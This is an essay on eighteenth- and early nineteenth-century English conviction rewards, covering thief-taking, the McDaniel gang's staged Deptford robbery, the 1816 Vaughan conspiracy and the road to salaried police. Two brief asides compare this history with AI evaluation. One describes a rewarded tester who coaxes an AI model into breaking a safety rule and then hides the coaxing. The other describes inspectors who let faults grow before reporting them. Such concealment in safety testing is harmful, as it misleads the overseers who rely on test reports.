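The number of £40 rewards the government paid rose from an average of 116.5 a year across the first two sample periods to 299.6 a year in 1780–84. A bigger incentive cannot explain the increase, because the sum on offer had not changed and the £100 reward had ended almost thirty years earlier. Prosecutions rose during a panic about crime, and the government paid more rewards because there were more convictions.

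Many of those convicted were hanged. The war with America had stopped the transportation of convicts there, which had been the courts' usual alternative to hanging, and in 1782 the Home Secretary refused to pardon robbers and burglars who had acted with great cruelty. Between 1783 and 1787, 231 people were hanged in London for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking, 68 per cent of all executions there. In the rest of the country, the same three offences accounted for 225 of 399 executions between 1780 and 1784.

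The rewards turned some partial verdicts into full ones, which put more people at risk of hanging. Some of those people must have died as a result, though nobody can say how many. Clayton and Shoemaker note that eight of the ten counties with the most executions per head were also among the top ten for rewards per head. But a similar overlap would be likely even if the rewards had no effect on verdicts, because a full conviction both earned the reward and made the prisoner liable to hang.

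Local attitudes greatly affected how often people were hanged for property crimes. King and Ward (2014), in *Rethinking the Bloody Code in Eighteenth-Century Britain*, compared executions for these crimes across the country between 1750 and 1775. London hanged 3.85 people a year for every 100,000 inhabitants, more than fifty times the average for the ten counties with the lowest rates. Merioneth, Glamorgan and Anglesey hanged nobody. Yet the preamble to the 1692 Act, in British History Online's text, describes robbers infesting the roads of Wales as well as England.

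The government could also reduce hangings without changing the rewards. According to London Lives, executions in London fell from 92 in 1787 to 25 in 1788, and averaged 22 a year for the rest of the century, while the £40 reward remained. Ministers used more pardons, and from 1787 they could send convicts to Australia. London Lives also cites disorder among the crowds at hangings and growing opposition to executing so many people at once.

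### "Blood money"

Clayton and Shoemaker think disgust at the rewards added to this opposition, and trace that disgust through the spread of the phrase "blood money". The earliest printed use they found is in a report of trials in Surrey in 1751, where a defendant said his accusers were thief-takers who swore "for what they call blood-money". By his account, the phrase was the thief-takers' own slang. It may have been common in speech for years before anyone printed it.

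The term "blood money" first appears in the Old Bailey Proceedings in 1774. A witness described people in a public house jeering at a watchman about the blood money he would get if a jury convicted Thomas Walsom of burglary, and saying he could buy a suit of clothes. A letter in a newspaper used the term in 1782 and listed jailers, thief-takers and hired constables among those who took the money. Francis Grose included it in his 1785 dictionary of slang and wrote that thief-takers had the job of supplying "subjects for a handsome execution" at the end of every session.

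By then defence lawyers were using the same idea in court. In a housebreaking case, William Garrow, who often accused prosecution witnesses of greed, asked the thief-taker Joseph Levy, "What is the price of the blood of ..." The jury acquitted the defendants.

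## The McDaniel gang: innocent men convicted for reward money

Garrow's question to Joseph Levy implied that a witness might stretch his evidence for a share of the reward. Some thief-takers did much worse, staging or inventing a robbery, blaming someone for it, and collecting the reward for the conviction. Their enemies called this thief-making. Jonathan Wild's accusers said in 1725 that he had sold innocent lives, but no jury ever ruled on the accusation. Juries did convict thief-takers of such crimes in 1756, after a constable in Kent broke up a group now known as the McDaniel gang.

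The gang's leading members were Stephen McDaniel and John Berry. Berry had been catching robbers in London since at least 1733. McDaniel had apparently worked for Henry Fielding, the magistrate at Bow Street, until Fielding dismissed him in 1751. According to London Lives, both men were involved in a thief-making scandal in 1747 and kept working as thief-takers afterwards.

### A robbery staged for the reward

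In the summer of 1754 McDaniel, Berry and two associates, James Salmon and James Egan, set out to earn two rewards at once. A fifth man, Thomas Blee, persuaded two young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to go with him to Deptford, in Kent, to steal. Salmon waited on the road there to be robbed. After the robbery Egan bought the stolen goods, and McDaniel arrested Kelly and Ellis. Blee got away, as the gang intended. Berry helped plan the scheme but stayed in the background.

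This gave the prosecution a victim who could describe the robbery, a buyer who could say where he had got the goods, and a thief-taker who could describe the arrest. To a jury, they would have looked like three strangers connected only by the crime. Kelly and Ellis had little defence, because they had taken Salmon's property. They were less innocent than some of the gang's other victims, since they had agreed to steal. But without Blee they would not have been on that road, and Salmon would not have been there for them to rob.

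With the £100 reward no longer available, convicting the two men was worth £40 each, or £80 in total. Most of the people who could claim a share were gang members, so the gang had few outsiders to pay. Five equal shares would have come to £16 each, more than twice what the median claimant would have received from two £40 rewards.

### How Joseph Cox exposed the gang

Joseph Cox was the high constable of the hundred of Blackheath, the senior constable in that part of Kent. His account of the case, published in 1756 as *A faithful narrative of the most wicked and inhuman transactions*, lists the main steps in its long title. Cox credited a "stroke of Providence" with first bringing the gang to his notice. He then arrested Blee and hid him so well that the others could not find out what had happened to him. Blee was the only person who could connect Kelly and Ellis with the thief-takers before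 the robbery, so the scheme depended on his silence.

In August 1754 Cox watched the other four at Maidstone, where visiting judges were holding the Kent Assizes, the county's criminal court. He let the prosecutors give their evidence, and arrested them and Berry only after the jury had convicted Kelly and Ellis of a capital crime.

Cox risked two men's lives by waiting until after the trial to arrest the gang. But if he had arrested them earlier, they could have said that they had made an honest mistake or had never meant to go through with it. Once the jury had convicted Kelly and Ellis, the gang had sworn to the story in court and qualified for the reward. The arrests came in time to save the two men from hanging.

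The jury had believed the gang, and the court's ordinary procedure had not exposed them. Cox succeeded because he got hold of one of the people who had planned the crime. The Crown used king's evidence against gangs of robbers in the same way.

### The hanging of Joshua Kidden

Cox's enquiries also uncovered an earlier case, in which nobody had intervened. *The lives of Stephen M'daniel, John Berry, James Egan*, a 1755 pamphlet, describes Joshua Kidden as a porter wrongly convicted of highway robbery on the evidence of McDaniel, Berry, Blee and other thief-takers. The supposed victim, Mary Jones, was working with the gang.

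Kidden said he was innocent until the end. His friends believed him, and so did the Ordinary of Newgate, the prison's chaplain, who spent his working life with condemned men and had heard many of them protest their innocence. Kidden was hanged anyway, on 4 February 1754. The crowd threw snowballs and, by one account London Lives quotes, behaved as if they were at a bear-baiting. (Cox's title page puts the hanging in 1756, which must be a mistake, as the pamphlet had already described it a year earlier.)

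London Lives suggests that the gang avoided the Old Bailey and took its cases to courts outside London. This is plausible, because Berry had been giving evidence at the Old Bailey for about twenty years and someone there might have become suspicious of him. Kidden seems to have been an exception, since he was hanged at Tyburn.

Without Cox, Kidden's innocence would probably never have been established. The people who doubted his guilt could not prove that Jones knew the men who had caught Kidden. Cox found the evidence more than six months after the hanging, while investigating a different robbery in another county.

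### Why the law struggled to punish killing by perjury

The prosecutors first charged McDaniel, Berry, Salmon and Egan as accessories to the robbery of Salmon. The jury accepted the evidence against them but gave a special verdict, stating what had happened and leaving the judges to decide whether it amounted to the crime charged. The judges decided that it did not, because robbery means taking property from someone against his will, and Salmon had arranged to lose his. Without a robbery, nobody could be an accessory to one. The Maidstone jury had therefore convicted Kelly and Ellis of a capital crime that, in law, had never taken place.

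In February 1756 an Old Bailey jury convicted all four men of a different offence, conspiring to bring a false prosecution to collect the reward. This was a misdemeanour, so the court could not sentence them to death. It sent them to prison and the pillory, a wooden frame that held an offender's head and hands while the public threw things at him.

The Kidden case was more serious, because a man had died. In June a jury convicted McDaniel, Berry and Mary Jones of murdering him, and the court sentenced all three to death. But lawyers doubted whether lying in court could count as murder. The three had not killed Kidden themselves; a jury had chosen to believe them, a judge had passed the sentence the law required, and the sheriff had carried it out. Another, practical objection was that honest people might refuse to testify in capital cases if witnesses could hang when their evidence turned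 out to be false. London already had trouble persuading people to testify in these cases.

The authorities never carried out the death sentences. London Lives gives two possible reasons: doubt about whether murder by perjury was a valid charge, and fear of what the thief-takers might reveal about officials who had worked with them. To support the second, it cites the heavy protection that the keeper of Newgate and one of the sheriffs gave McDaniel and Berry in the pillory. This is weak evidence by itself, since a sheriff's job included stopping crowds from killing prisoners. But the protection was uneven, and the crowd killed Egan when he stood in the pillory.

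A group that plotted to have two men hanged for £80 in reward money faced only prison and the pillory, while robbing someone of a few shillings on the highway carried a mandatory death sentence. The pillory killed Egan, but the danger depended on the crowd and on how hard the officers tried to hold it back, so thief-takers who expected officials to protect them had less to fear.

### John Waller, who worked alone

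About twenty years earlier, John Waller had tried to do much the same thing alone. Clayton and Shoemaker describe how he repeatedly prosecuted innocent men for highway robbery between 1730 and 1732, when a London conviction was worth £140.

Waller did badly in court, where many judges and jurors distrusted him. Juries acquitted several of the men he accused and convicted a few others, but the judges doubted his evidence, and all but one of the condemned men received a reprieve. The exception was James Dalton, a well-known street robber who was hanged in 1730. Dalton's reputation may have made the jury readier to believe Waller and the judges less inclined to save Dalton.

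In January 1732 Waller, calling himself John Trevor, swore before a justice that John Edlin and another man had attacked him on the highway. This time the authorities prosecuted Waller. Executed Today (2019), a website about historical executions, quotes the charge that he had tried to deprive Edlin of "his good Name, his Life, his Goods, and Chattels". The court sentenced him to the pillory. He had stood there for only a few minutes when Edward Dalton, James's brother, attacked and killed him.

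Executed Today counts at least seven deaths in the pillory during the eighteenth century. Two of the dead, Waller and Egan, had tried to have men hanged for money. Dalton was hanged later in 1732 for killing Waller in revenge. That was clearly murder in law, but in 1756 it was still unsettled whether Kidden's accusers had murdered him.

### Why judges suspected Waller and believed the gang

Waller was always the victim and the main witness, and a case rested largely on whether the jury believed him. Anyone who had seen him in court before could ask why robbers kept choosing him and why he could always identify them. He evidently saw this problem, because he called himself Trevor when he accused Edlin.

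Gang members could take turns playing the victim. Mary Jones did so against Kidden, and Salmon against Kelly and Ellis, so neither had to explain being robbed so often. Several people supported each story, and in the Kent case there were also real stolen goods, so a court looking for corroboration would have found plenty. The judges needed to know whether the witnesses were working together, but they were unlikely to find out in a short trial.

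The gang could also move between courts. A judge at the Maidstone assizes was less likely than a regular Old Bailey judge to know which thief-takers had been in trouble in London. The Treasury's records would not have helped him much, because they rarely listed everyone who received a reward.

But the authorities might have detected the gang, since the scandal of 1747 had given them a warning about McDaniel and Berry. Ruth Paley, a historian of London's thief-takers in this period, thinks that Fielding and the rest of the legal establishment must have known what was going on. In her view, officials left the thief-takers alone because acting against them could have exposed corruption throughout London's criminal courts. If she is right, the two frauds differed as much in their usefulness to the authorities as in skill, because the gang's members had caught real robbers while Waller offered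 the authorities nothing.

Someone who would be rewarded for proving that an AI model had broken a safety rule could copy the Deptford plan by coaxing the model into breaking the rule, then reporting the result without mentioning the coaxing. As with Kelly and Ellis, the offence would be real and the evidence would look sound. A second tester would need the complete record of the test, including the failed attempts, to see how much of the behaviour the first tester had caused.

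### Defence lawyers and corroboration

Until the 1730s, a person on trial for a felony in England could not have a lawyer question the witnesses. Judges then began to let defence lawyers examine and cross-examine them. In *The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century*, the legal historian John Langbein (1999) argues that judges did so because of changes on the prosecution's side. Solicitors were doing more to investigate cases and prepare witnesses for prosecutors, and the rewards had increased the danger that witnesses would lie.

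The historian J. M. Beattie accepts this account and adds that the government was paying prosecution costs, including solicitors' and barristers' fees, in a number of felony cases. People had seen the old trial as a fairly even contest between accuser and accused. It was much less even once the accuser had a lawyer, prepared witnesses and £140 at stake, while the prisoner had to conduct his own defence.

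The timing fits Langbein's explanation, because the change came while the £100 reward was in force and within a few years of Waller's false prosecutions. But Langbein has to infer the judges' motives largely from circumstances, so it is hard to say how much the rewards mattered compared with the growing use of solicitors.

Langbein also connects false witnesses with judges' growing reluctance to let a jury convict on an accomplice's word without supporting evidence from another source. Their caution made sense when a robber like John Wills could save his own life by naming somebody else. But it also made supporting evidence worth paying for, as when Nicholas Tutton received £16 for backing up Wills.

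Neither change would have done much to stop the McDaniel gang. The demand for corroboration applied to accomplices, and the only accomplice in the Deptford robbery, Blee, stayed out of sight. The others came to court as a victim, a buyer and a thief-taker, and they corroborated one another. Cross-examination might have shaken their story, but few prisoners had a lawyer to do it. *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America* (Larson, 2023) describes the English change as piecemeal, and London Lives' *The Criminal Trial* says that lawyers were rarely present until late in the century. A porter like Kidden probably could not have afforded one. Even a prisoner with a lawyer had to address the jury himself, because his lawyer had no general right to do so until 1836.

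Prisoners without lawyers could still attack a witness's motives, and the scandal gave them a better chance of succeeding. In 1750, before the scandal, two men on trial for highway robbery said that the officer who testified against them would swear away anyone's life "for a trifle". Fielding came forward to praise the officer's honesty, and the jury convicted them. In 1758 the highwayman William Page told the court that his alleged accomplice, William Darwell, would have accused anybody to save himself, and had long been connected with Fielding's half-brother and successor, John. The jury acquitted Page. In 1762 another highwayman, Paul Lewis, called the constable in his case a "thief-catcher" and was also acquitted.

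Three trials are too few to show a trend, and the juries may have had other reasons. But Page was notorious, and John Fielding had been after him for some time. If he was guilty, mistrust of thief-takers had helped to free a real robber. The gang's perjury may have done similar damage in many trials unconnected to the gang, because jurors who had heard about Kidden had good reason to doubt truthful witnesses too.

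### How common was thief-making?

Historians disagree about how typical the McDaniel gang was. Paley thinks corruption among thief-takers was endemic. She identifies 34 thief-takers working in London between 1745 and 1754, and calls twelve of them leading figures. According to London Lives, many thief-takers then had criminal records, and one, Edward Mullins, had belonged to a gang of robbers known as the Royal Family. Paley argues that courts believed thief-takers far too readily during the panic about crime after 1748, and that thief-takers used perjury, extortion and blackmail to make money and harm their enemies.

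Clayton and Shoemaker draw on reward payments, trial reports and earlier research, and find little evidence of widespread corruption apart from the Wild and McDaniel scandals, though they count Waller as a clear case. Beattie looked at thief-takers in the City of London in the early 1730s and found one possible case of corruption, an entrapment in 1732. Some prisoners said that their accusers were lying for the reward, but a guilty man facing the gallows also had a strong reason to say so. Clayton and Shoemaker also think that historians have assumed corruption too easily, by supposing that nobody could catch thieves for a living without becoming involved with them.

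Part of the disagreement may come from the dates, since thief-taking could have been fairly honest in 1730 and much less so in 1750. Beattie's thief-takers worked in the early 1730s and Paley's around mid-century, when more people collected rewards repeatedly. By Clayton and Shoemaker's count, the proportion of reward recipients who appeared at more than one court session rose from about one in twelve in 1728–33 to about one in six in 1749–52, although Clayton and Shoemaker had to infer many of the later names from trial reports. Nineteen of Paley's 34 men appear among the later recipients, eleven of them more than once.

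The trial reports cannot settle the question any better than the payment records can, as one of Berry's early cases shows. In 1733 he told the Old Bailey that he had seen George Sutton and some others, whose characters he knew, going into Marylebone Fields one Sunday evening. Three quarters of an hour later he heard of a robbery. The next day he went to see the victim, Philip Turst, and asked whether he would know the robbers again. Turst said he would, and that he believed one of them was a Sutton.

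Clayton and Shoemaker use this as an example of early detective work, and it may well have been. Berry knew the local criminals, noticed something suspicious and followed it up. But he had no official duty to investigate, and he did not explain how he had found Turst. He could have suggested Sutton's name to Turst, or known about the robbery beforehand. Only his later career gives any reason to suspect this, so there would be no such reason to suspect a thief-taker who was never caught.

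The evidence is weaker outside London. Clayton and Shoemaker found no sign of thief-takers in the six counties of the Western Circuit, where very few names appear in more than one case, but they did not have full lists of who was paid. If the McDaniel gang did prefer courts outside London, a study of the Old Bailey would miss most of the gang's work.

About sixty years later, when the public was again accusing officers of thief-making, the radical publisher William Hone reprinted the gang's story. According to the title page, in the Hone Archive's *Hone's Interesting History of the Memorable Blood Conspiracy*, the four men swore away the lives of "seventy poor creatures" and received £1,720 from the Treasury. These figures are hard to reconcile, since seventy convictions at £40 each would have brought in £2,800, and £1,720 is the reward for exactly 43. The gang may have shared some of the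 rewards with outsiders, or some of the accused may have been acquitted. Hone also promised notes "applicable to present circumstances", so he had a reason to make the story shocking.

If the £1,720 is correct and came entirely from £40 rewards, it equals about four and a half months of such payments nationwide, at the average rate in Clayton and Shoemaker's first two sample periods. Spread over the gang's active years, that would be a small part of the reward system. But others were also in a position to cheat. Between 1749 and 1751, known thief-takers and Fielding's men made up almost a fifth of the people who received rewards in London, and they took part in almost half of the rewarded cases. Even a dishonest minority of them could have affected a disproportionate number of trials.

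## From Bow Street to public police, 1749 to 1856

When Joseph Cox arrested the McDaniel gang in 1754, the magistrate Henry Fielding had been trying for five years to bring thief-taking under official control. In 1856, Parliament required every county in England and Wales to have a police force. Between those dates, wages gradually replaced rewards as the main income of the men who caught criminals in London, but public officers continued to collect rewards after the private thief-takers had gone.

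| From | Who caught criminals | Fixed pay | Payment by results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1749 | Bow Street Runners | A retainer | Statutory rewards; rewards and fees from victims |
| 1763 | Thief-takers attached to rotation offices | None | Statutory rewards |
| 1792 | Constables at seven public police offices | 12s. a week, rising to 25s. by 1821 | Statutory rewards; private rewards; shares of fines |
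| 1829 | Metropolitan Police | About 21s. a week | Mainly private rewards and shares of fines |

### Fielding's Runners

Fielding, better known as a novelist, became a Westminster magistrate in 1748. Over the next two years he gathered a small group of constables, former constables, prison officers and thief-takers, and sent them out from his house in Bow Street to arrest serious offenders. People later called them the Bow Street Runners. Fielding paid them a retainer, and they kept whatever rewards they earned. According to London Lives, he hoped his supervision would protect them from the accusations of corruption made against other thief-takers.

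But Fielding needed men who knew London's criminals, and many of those men were already thief-takers. His clerk, Joshua Brogden, had long-standing connections with them. London Lives finds some evidence that John Berry, as well as Stephen McDaniel, worked for Fielding in the early days. Fielding soon got rid of the worst recruits and claimed that the rest were all constables or former constables, but he kept their names secret. In 1751 he also defended thief-taking in print.

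At first the Runners made collecting rewards more of a regular occupation. Clayton and Shoemaker found 20 men who collected at more than one court session in 1749–52, and 18 of them were known thief-takers or Runners. Repeat collectors made up 17.3 per cent of London's reward recipients in those years, up from 8.4 per cent around 1730.

The main change was that a magistrate now examined the evidence before it reached court. Fielding questioned witnesses separately and waited for them to contradict each other, which might have exposed a group like the McDaniel gang. His half-brother John, who took over in 1754, held suspects while he advertised in newspapers for other victims and witnesses to come forward. Between 1756 and 1766, more than a third of the accused felons whom Middlesex magistrates sent to the Old Bailey came through Bow Street.

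The Fieldings were not neutral examiners, however, because they used these hearings to strengthen weak prosecutions, and convictions helped to pay their men. They also reported on their own success. In December 1753 Henry Fielding wrote that people had heard of only one street robbery in the few weeks since the government began to fund the Runners, and that his men had caught the suspect at once. London Lives found four Old Bailey trials for violent thefts committed between 10 November and 4 December of that year.

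### Public money and the dispute over shares

The government stopped offering the £100 reward for London street robbers in June 1752. Fielding had advised the Privy Council, the Crown's senior advisers, to end it. Critics said the reward encouraged perjury and made jurors reluctant to convict. The government had also paid £11,900 for 119 of these rewards since 1748, and ministers could see no fall in crime. Cox exposed the McDaniel gang two years after the reward ended, so that scandal cannot have been the reason, although McDaniel and Berry's earlier scandal of 1747 may have contributed.

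The Runners lost much of their potential income. The government gave Fielding £200 a year from 1753 and £400 from 1757, but even £400 equalled only ten statutory rewards of £40, and it also had to cover clerks and newspaper advertisements. The Runners therefore still lived mainly on these rewards and on payments from victims who hired them.

In 1754 Fielding tried to get his men more of the £40 reward by asking the government to rule that only the people who made the arrest could claim a share. The Attorney General refused, because judges had always divided the money among everyone who helped, "in proportion to the share each had" in bringing the offender to justice, and he thought they were right. If Fielding had won, victims would often have received nothing for prosecuting, and more of the money would have gone to men who gave evidence for a living.

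### Salaried officers who still earned rewards

From 1763, other London magistrates copied Bow Street by opening rotation offices, where justices took turns to sit and thief-takers waited to pursue offenders. These thief-takers received no retainer. In 1786, a judge accused an officer from one of these offices of having "strained the evidence" in a robbery trial. An average of at least eight or nine Bow Street Runners gave evidence at every Old Bailey session in the 1770s and 1780s.

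In 1785 ministers proposed a single police district for the whole of London, under central command. The City of London objected to losing control of its own policing, and the bill failed. The City set up its own patrol the same year, with blue uniforms and cutlasses.

In 1792 Parliament accepted a more modest plan, the Middlesex Justices Act, which created seven public police offices outside the City, each with salaried magistrates and a few constables. The magistrates no longer had to live on fees from the people who came before them, but a constable earned only 12 shillings a week, or about £31 a year. Even earlier in the century, an artisan family had needed about £40 a year.

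Parliament did not expect constables to live on their salary. *Trading in Police Services* (Radzinowicz, 1953) explains that officials regarded it as a retaining fee and expected the public to pay the rest. By 1816 the salary had risen to a guinea a week, or about £55 a year. Officers did not tell magistrates how much they made from rewards, fees and shares of fines, but magistrates guessed it was another £70 to £90 a year. One magistrate admitted that he and his colleagues had no idea where to draw the line.

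Fines gave officers a financial interest in small offences as well as serious ones. A magistrate at the Union Hall office said in 1817 that it had collected £350 in two months from bakers who sold underweight loaves, and that much of this went to the officers. Even magistrates who gained nothing from a fine sometimes imposed one on an offender they would otherwise have sent to prison, because a prison sentence would have earned the officer nothing.

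### The scandal of 1816

In 1816 the authorities uncovered two groups that had been creating criminals for the reward. The lord mayor investigated one in the City, which came to light through the trial of Quin, Riorton and Connolly for making counterfeit shillings. The Newgate Calendar's *Thomas Brock, John Pelham and Michael Power*, named after the witnesses who had helped to convict the three men, claims that men employed to detect crime had been luring people into it for ten years. The Newgate Calendar was popular crime writing, so the ten years may be an exaggeration.

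The Bow Street magistrates investigated the other group, and the suspects included one of their own officers, George Vaughan of the Bow Street patrol. The Newgate Calendar, as reprinted by Ex-Classics, describes how he and Robert Mackey used a former naval officer named William Drake to recruit five burglars, one of them a boy of thirteen. Their first attempt, on a house in Gray's Inn Lane, failed because a watchman was nearby. For the second, they chose the house of a Mrs M'Donald at Hoxton. Vaughan provided money, skeleton keys and a crowbar. George Brown kept Mrs M'Donald away from home, Drake led the five to the house, and Vaughan and Mackey arrived to arrest them.

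If juries had convicted all five on the full charge, the rewards would have totalled £200, more than three and a half years' basic pay for a police office constable. Vaughan had promised Drake a share of the money.

The plan closely resembled the McDaniel gang's robbery at Deptford, with Drake in the role Thomas Blee had played. But the gang had used a false victim, and the judges later decided that taking his property by arrangement was not robbery. Vaughan chose a real householder, who apparently knew nothing about the plan. Vaughan could also make the arrests as an officer doing his job, so a jury had less reason to wonder why he was there.

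The evidence again came from inside the group, when Drake testified against the others and Mackey confessed. The publisher William Hone, who despised Drake as a known forger and liar, accepted his story because other witnesses supported it. On 21 September 1816 a Middlesex jury convicted Vaughan, Mackey and Brown of conspiracy, and the court sent them to prison for five years. Two days later another jury found Vaughan guilty of helping to arrange a different burglary, in which the thief took thirty yards of cloth.

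### What officers told Parliament

A House of Commons committee was already investigating London's police. Its chairman presented the first findings on 1 July 1816, nearly three months before Vaughan's trial, according to *Police of the Metropolis* in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He spoke mainly about the licensing of public houses and the rising number of prisoners, and Hansard's summary does not mention rewards.

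John Townshend, one of the best-known Runners, testified that officers had the power to "turn the scale" and called them "dangerous creatures" because "profit, is in the scale". Another witness, John Shelton, who had been a clerk at the Old Bailey for more than thirty years, thought it probable that rewards "warp the minds of witnesses". Townshend, who had been paid under the reward system for decades, thought officers should have a salary of about £100 to £120 a year, which would put them "above temptation".

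The committee returned to the subject the following year, after the trials. According to Hansard's *Police of the Metropolis* for 1817, its chairman, Henry Grey Bennet, said that every witness wanted to abolish rewards for convictions. There had been three trials in a year for conspiracies to earn these rewards. Another member of Parliament described officers who had paid a lawyer to prosecute people for a street quarrel, because a conviction would bring in £80.

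Bennet moved to abolish the rewards on 2 March 1818. According to Hansard, he argued that officers left young thieves alone until they progressed to larger crimes. An officer gained little by arresting a boy for petty theft, but boys who went on to commit burglary were "worth their weight", meaning £40 each. The committee had found that most of a group of 200 boys in custody had been there several times before, one of them 80 times. This fits Bennet's argument, but short sentences and families with no other way to live could also explain it.

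Bennet also said that rewards helped guilty people escape. The first question to officers and other witnesses at a trial was often what they would gain from a conviction. Witnesses felt that this attacked their characters, so they became hard to find, and as a result, by his account, juries often acquitted people who were plainly guilty. Finally, he said that rewards led to conspiracies, citing the McDaniel gang, about twenty victims of a similar scheme in 1772, and the cases of 1816. He added that the Crown had recently put off an execution in Newgate because it suspected another conspiracy. Bennet's figure of seventy people convicted on McDaniel's evidence also appears on Hone's title page, so it may not be independent confirmation.

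Parliament ended the automatic rewards that year. Bennet kept the Tyburn tickets and the payment to families of people killed while pursuing robbers. In place of the £40, he proposed letting judges award prosecutors and witnesses their expenses in any felony case, whether or not the jury convicted. A victim who received his expenses after an acquittal could afford to bring a case without needing to win it. The full title of the House of Commons' *A bill for repealing such parts of several acts* lists making prosecution easier as a purpose alongside abolishing rewards.

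### Did the reward or private status do the harm?

Vaughan was a public officer who worked for magistrates, and he did much the same thing as the private thief-takers McDaniel and Berry. Thief-making was therefore not limited to private thief-takers. In both cases the money depended on a conviction, and the people who would receive it could choose whom to accuse.

Much smaller payments had a similar effect. The reward for arresting a vagrant, someone who begged or wandered without a settled home, rose over the century from 2 shillings to as much as 10. In six months of 1748, the Westminster constable Thomas Sherratt earned £7 by arresting fourteen vagrants, perhaps honestly. But in 1817 Bennet's committee reported that officers were swearing that people were vagrants to collect the 10 shillings. Some of them wondered whether this paid better than catching felons.

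Most private people who shared in a £40 reward did so only once, as victims or witnesses, and there is little sign that many of them invented crimes. A shopkeeper who had been robbed had no supply of suspects and no practice at giving evidence. The danger of invented crimes was greatest when the same men could earn rewards repeatedly, whether or not they held a public post.

Public officers could also be corrupt when no reward was offered. Charles Hitchen, the City's under-marshal, took money from thieves and brothel keepers for leaving them alone. Paying officers a salary removes the profit from accusing innocent people, but they can still sell protection or do very little. The Gin Act of 1751 offered informers no significant payment for reporting unlicensed sellers, and London Lives notes that few prosecutions followed.

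A government AI regulator could recreate the thief-takers' incentive by paying its inspectors a bonus for every serious breach they proved. If minor faults earned them nothing, they would also have a reason to wait until a fault became serious before reporting it, as Bennet said officers did with young thieves.

### The new police

In 1829 Sir Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, persuaded Parliament to create the Metropolitan Police. Two commissioners who answered to him took over policing from the parishes in and around London, except in the City. Constables patrolled in uniform for about a guinea a week, no more than a police-office constable had earned in 1811.

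Peel did not see the new force as a rejection of payment by results. In a letter that October, he wrote that he was "very far from being prepared to admit" that higher salaries would improve efficiency. Edwin Chadwick, a reformer who wanted police to prevent crime, argued the same year that the only dependable motives for policemen were "their naked pecuniary interests". According to Radzinowicz, officials kept wages low both to save money and because they approved of extra pay for extra effort.

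The new police could therefore still accept rewards. An officer earned 20 shillings for catching an army deserter, and a private person who badly wanted an arrest might offer as much as £500. The force later tightened its rules. Police orders of 1855 required officers to get the commissioners' permission before applying for a share of a customs or tax penalty. The commissioners also had to approve each payment and know who received it, whereas magistrates in 1816 had not known what their officers earned.

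The Bow Street Runners survived alongside the new force for ten years. They worked largely for people outside London who wanted an experienced detective and could pay for one, until Parliament abolished them in 1839. That same year Parliament allowed counties to set up their own police forces, and in 1856 it required them to. Local taxes covered most of the cost. The Treasury paid a quarter of the cost of pay and clothing if government inspectors judged the force efficient.

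### Did the abuses bring about public police?

Reformers used the abuses to argue for change. London Lives presents the Runners as Fielding's response to corrupt thief-takers as well as to gangs of robbers. Bennet was still telling the McDaniel story in Parliament more than sixty years after Cox made his arrests, and the rewards he attacked ended within months. The scandals probably played a large part in ending them, although the committee had heard about the problem before Vaughan's trial.

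The link with the police is much weaker. Seventy-five years passed between the exposure of the McDaniel gang in 1754 and the founding of the Metropolitan Police, and the government spent more on rewards during that time. Rewards averaged almost £9,280 a year between 1775 and 1816, and more than £12,000 a year in the last six years of that period. Officials would probably not have kept paying so much for convictions if the scandal had turned them against the practice.

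Ruth Paley argues that officials knew about thief-making and feared what an investigation would reveal. If she is right, they had reason to treat the McDaniel gang as a few wicked men and leave the system alone, which may explain why the scandal had so little effect. In 1818 even the committee that attacked rewards rejected a centrally run preventive police as something a free country would find odious.

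Historians have several other explanations. J. M. Beattie, who wrote a history of the Runners, sees a shift in the 1780s from catching offenders to preventing crime. Prevention would have required wages even if every thief-taker had been honest, because a patrolman who frightens off a robber produces no conviction and so earns no £40 reward. By 1797 Bow Street had 68 men on its patrols.

Elaine Reynolds, in *Before the Bobbies* (1998), puts more weight on the parishes. From 1735 they obtained Acts of Parliament that let them tax residents to hire watchmen, beginning with two wealthy Westminster parishes. By 1800 nearly all of London's watchmen earned a salary. On this view, Peel took over and unified a system of public policing that local taxpayers had been building for almost a century. Thief-takers contributed little to this system, since they pursued people after a crime rather than patrolling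 the streets as watchmen did. Paley, too, has argued that parish policing was better than Peel's supporters claimed.

If the watch had improved so much, its weaknesses cannot fully explain why Parliament replaced it. Laverick and Joyce think the main problem was that no one was in overall charge (*The reform of policing the Metropolis, 1798-1829*). They count 5,683 constables, watchmen and patrolmen in London in 1828, or one for every 266 inhabitants, a higher proportion than in England and Wales today. But these men worked for parishes, the City, Bow Street, eight other police offices and various private groups. Two parishes met in the middle of St James's Street, and the watchmen on either side followed different rules. A police magistrate said in 1822 that during a disturbance it was "an even chance" whether parish constables would join the mob.

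This explanation fits the 1829 reform well because Peel's Act dealt directly with divided control. Laverick and Joyce also describe a widespread belief that crime was rising. Peel told Parliament in 1828 that the number of people committed for trial had grown by 5,000 in five years. Population growth or more active policing could have caused this increase, but Parliament could act on the belief whether or not it was true.

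Fear of disorder mattered too. The authorities lost control of London's streets during the Gordon Riots of June 1780, and new patrols and the failed bill of 1785 followed. In January 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, asked for an inquiry into the night watch after a murderer killed two families in east London, though according to Hansard he admitted that no police could have prevented such crimes. The historian Clive Emsley, whom Laverick and Joyce cite, notes that for most of the eighteenth century "police" meant the general management of a town. Many people who wanted better police were therefore thinking about streets, crowds and public houses as well as thieves.

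Tim Hitchcock and Robert Shoemaker, in London Lives, emphasize pressure from poorer Londoners. Gangs freed prisoners by force, crowds fought constables, and defendants told juries that the Runners were only thief-takers. Magistrates repeatedly had to change their methods in response. On this account, the thief-takers' abuses contributed to reform indirectly, because distrust of thief-takers made it harder for the Fieldings to win cases and encouraged them to collect better evidence. This explanation applies more clearly to Bow Street in the 1750s than to Peel's police.

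Fear of the state was another cause of the long delay. Many people in England associated a national police with France, where they thought it served an overbearing government. Parishes and the City also wanted to keep control of the men they paid for. In 1751 a parliamentary committee proposed giving magistrates more power over the parish watch, but the parishes defeated the plan. In 1822 a committee under Peel concluded that an effective police was hard to reconcile with English freedom. Peel got his Act through Parliament in 1829, but only after leaving the City out of it.

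## Prosecution associations: private enforcement paid by subscription

While Parliament argued about police, property owners all over England joined prosecution associations, local clubs whose members paid subscriptions to fund the pursuit and prosecution of anyone who robbed them. These clubs were private, like the thief-takers, and they also offered rewards for convictions. But there is little sign that they staged crimes or accused innocent people, so they are the strongest English evidence that private enforcement did not have to end in thief-making.

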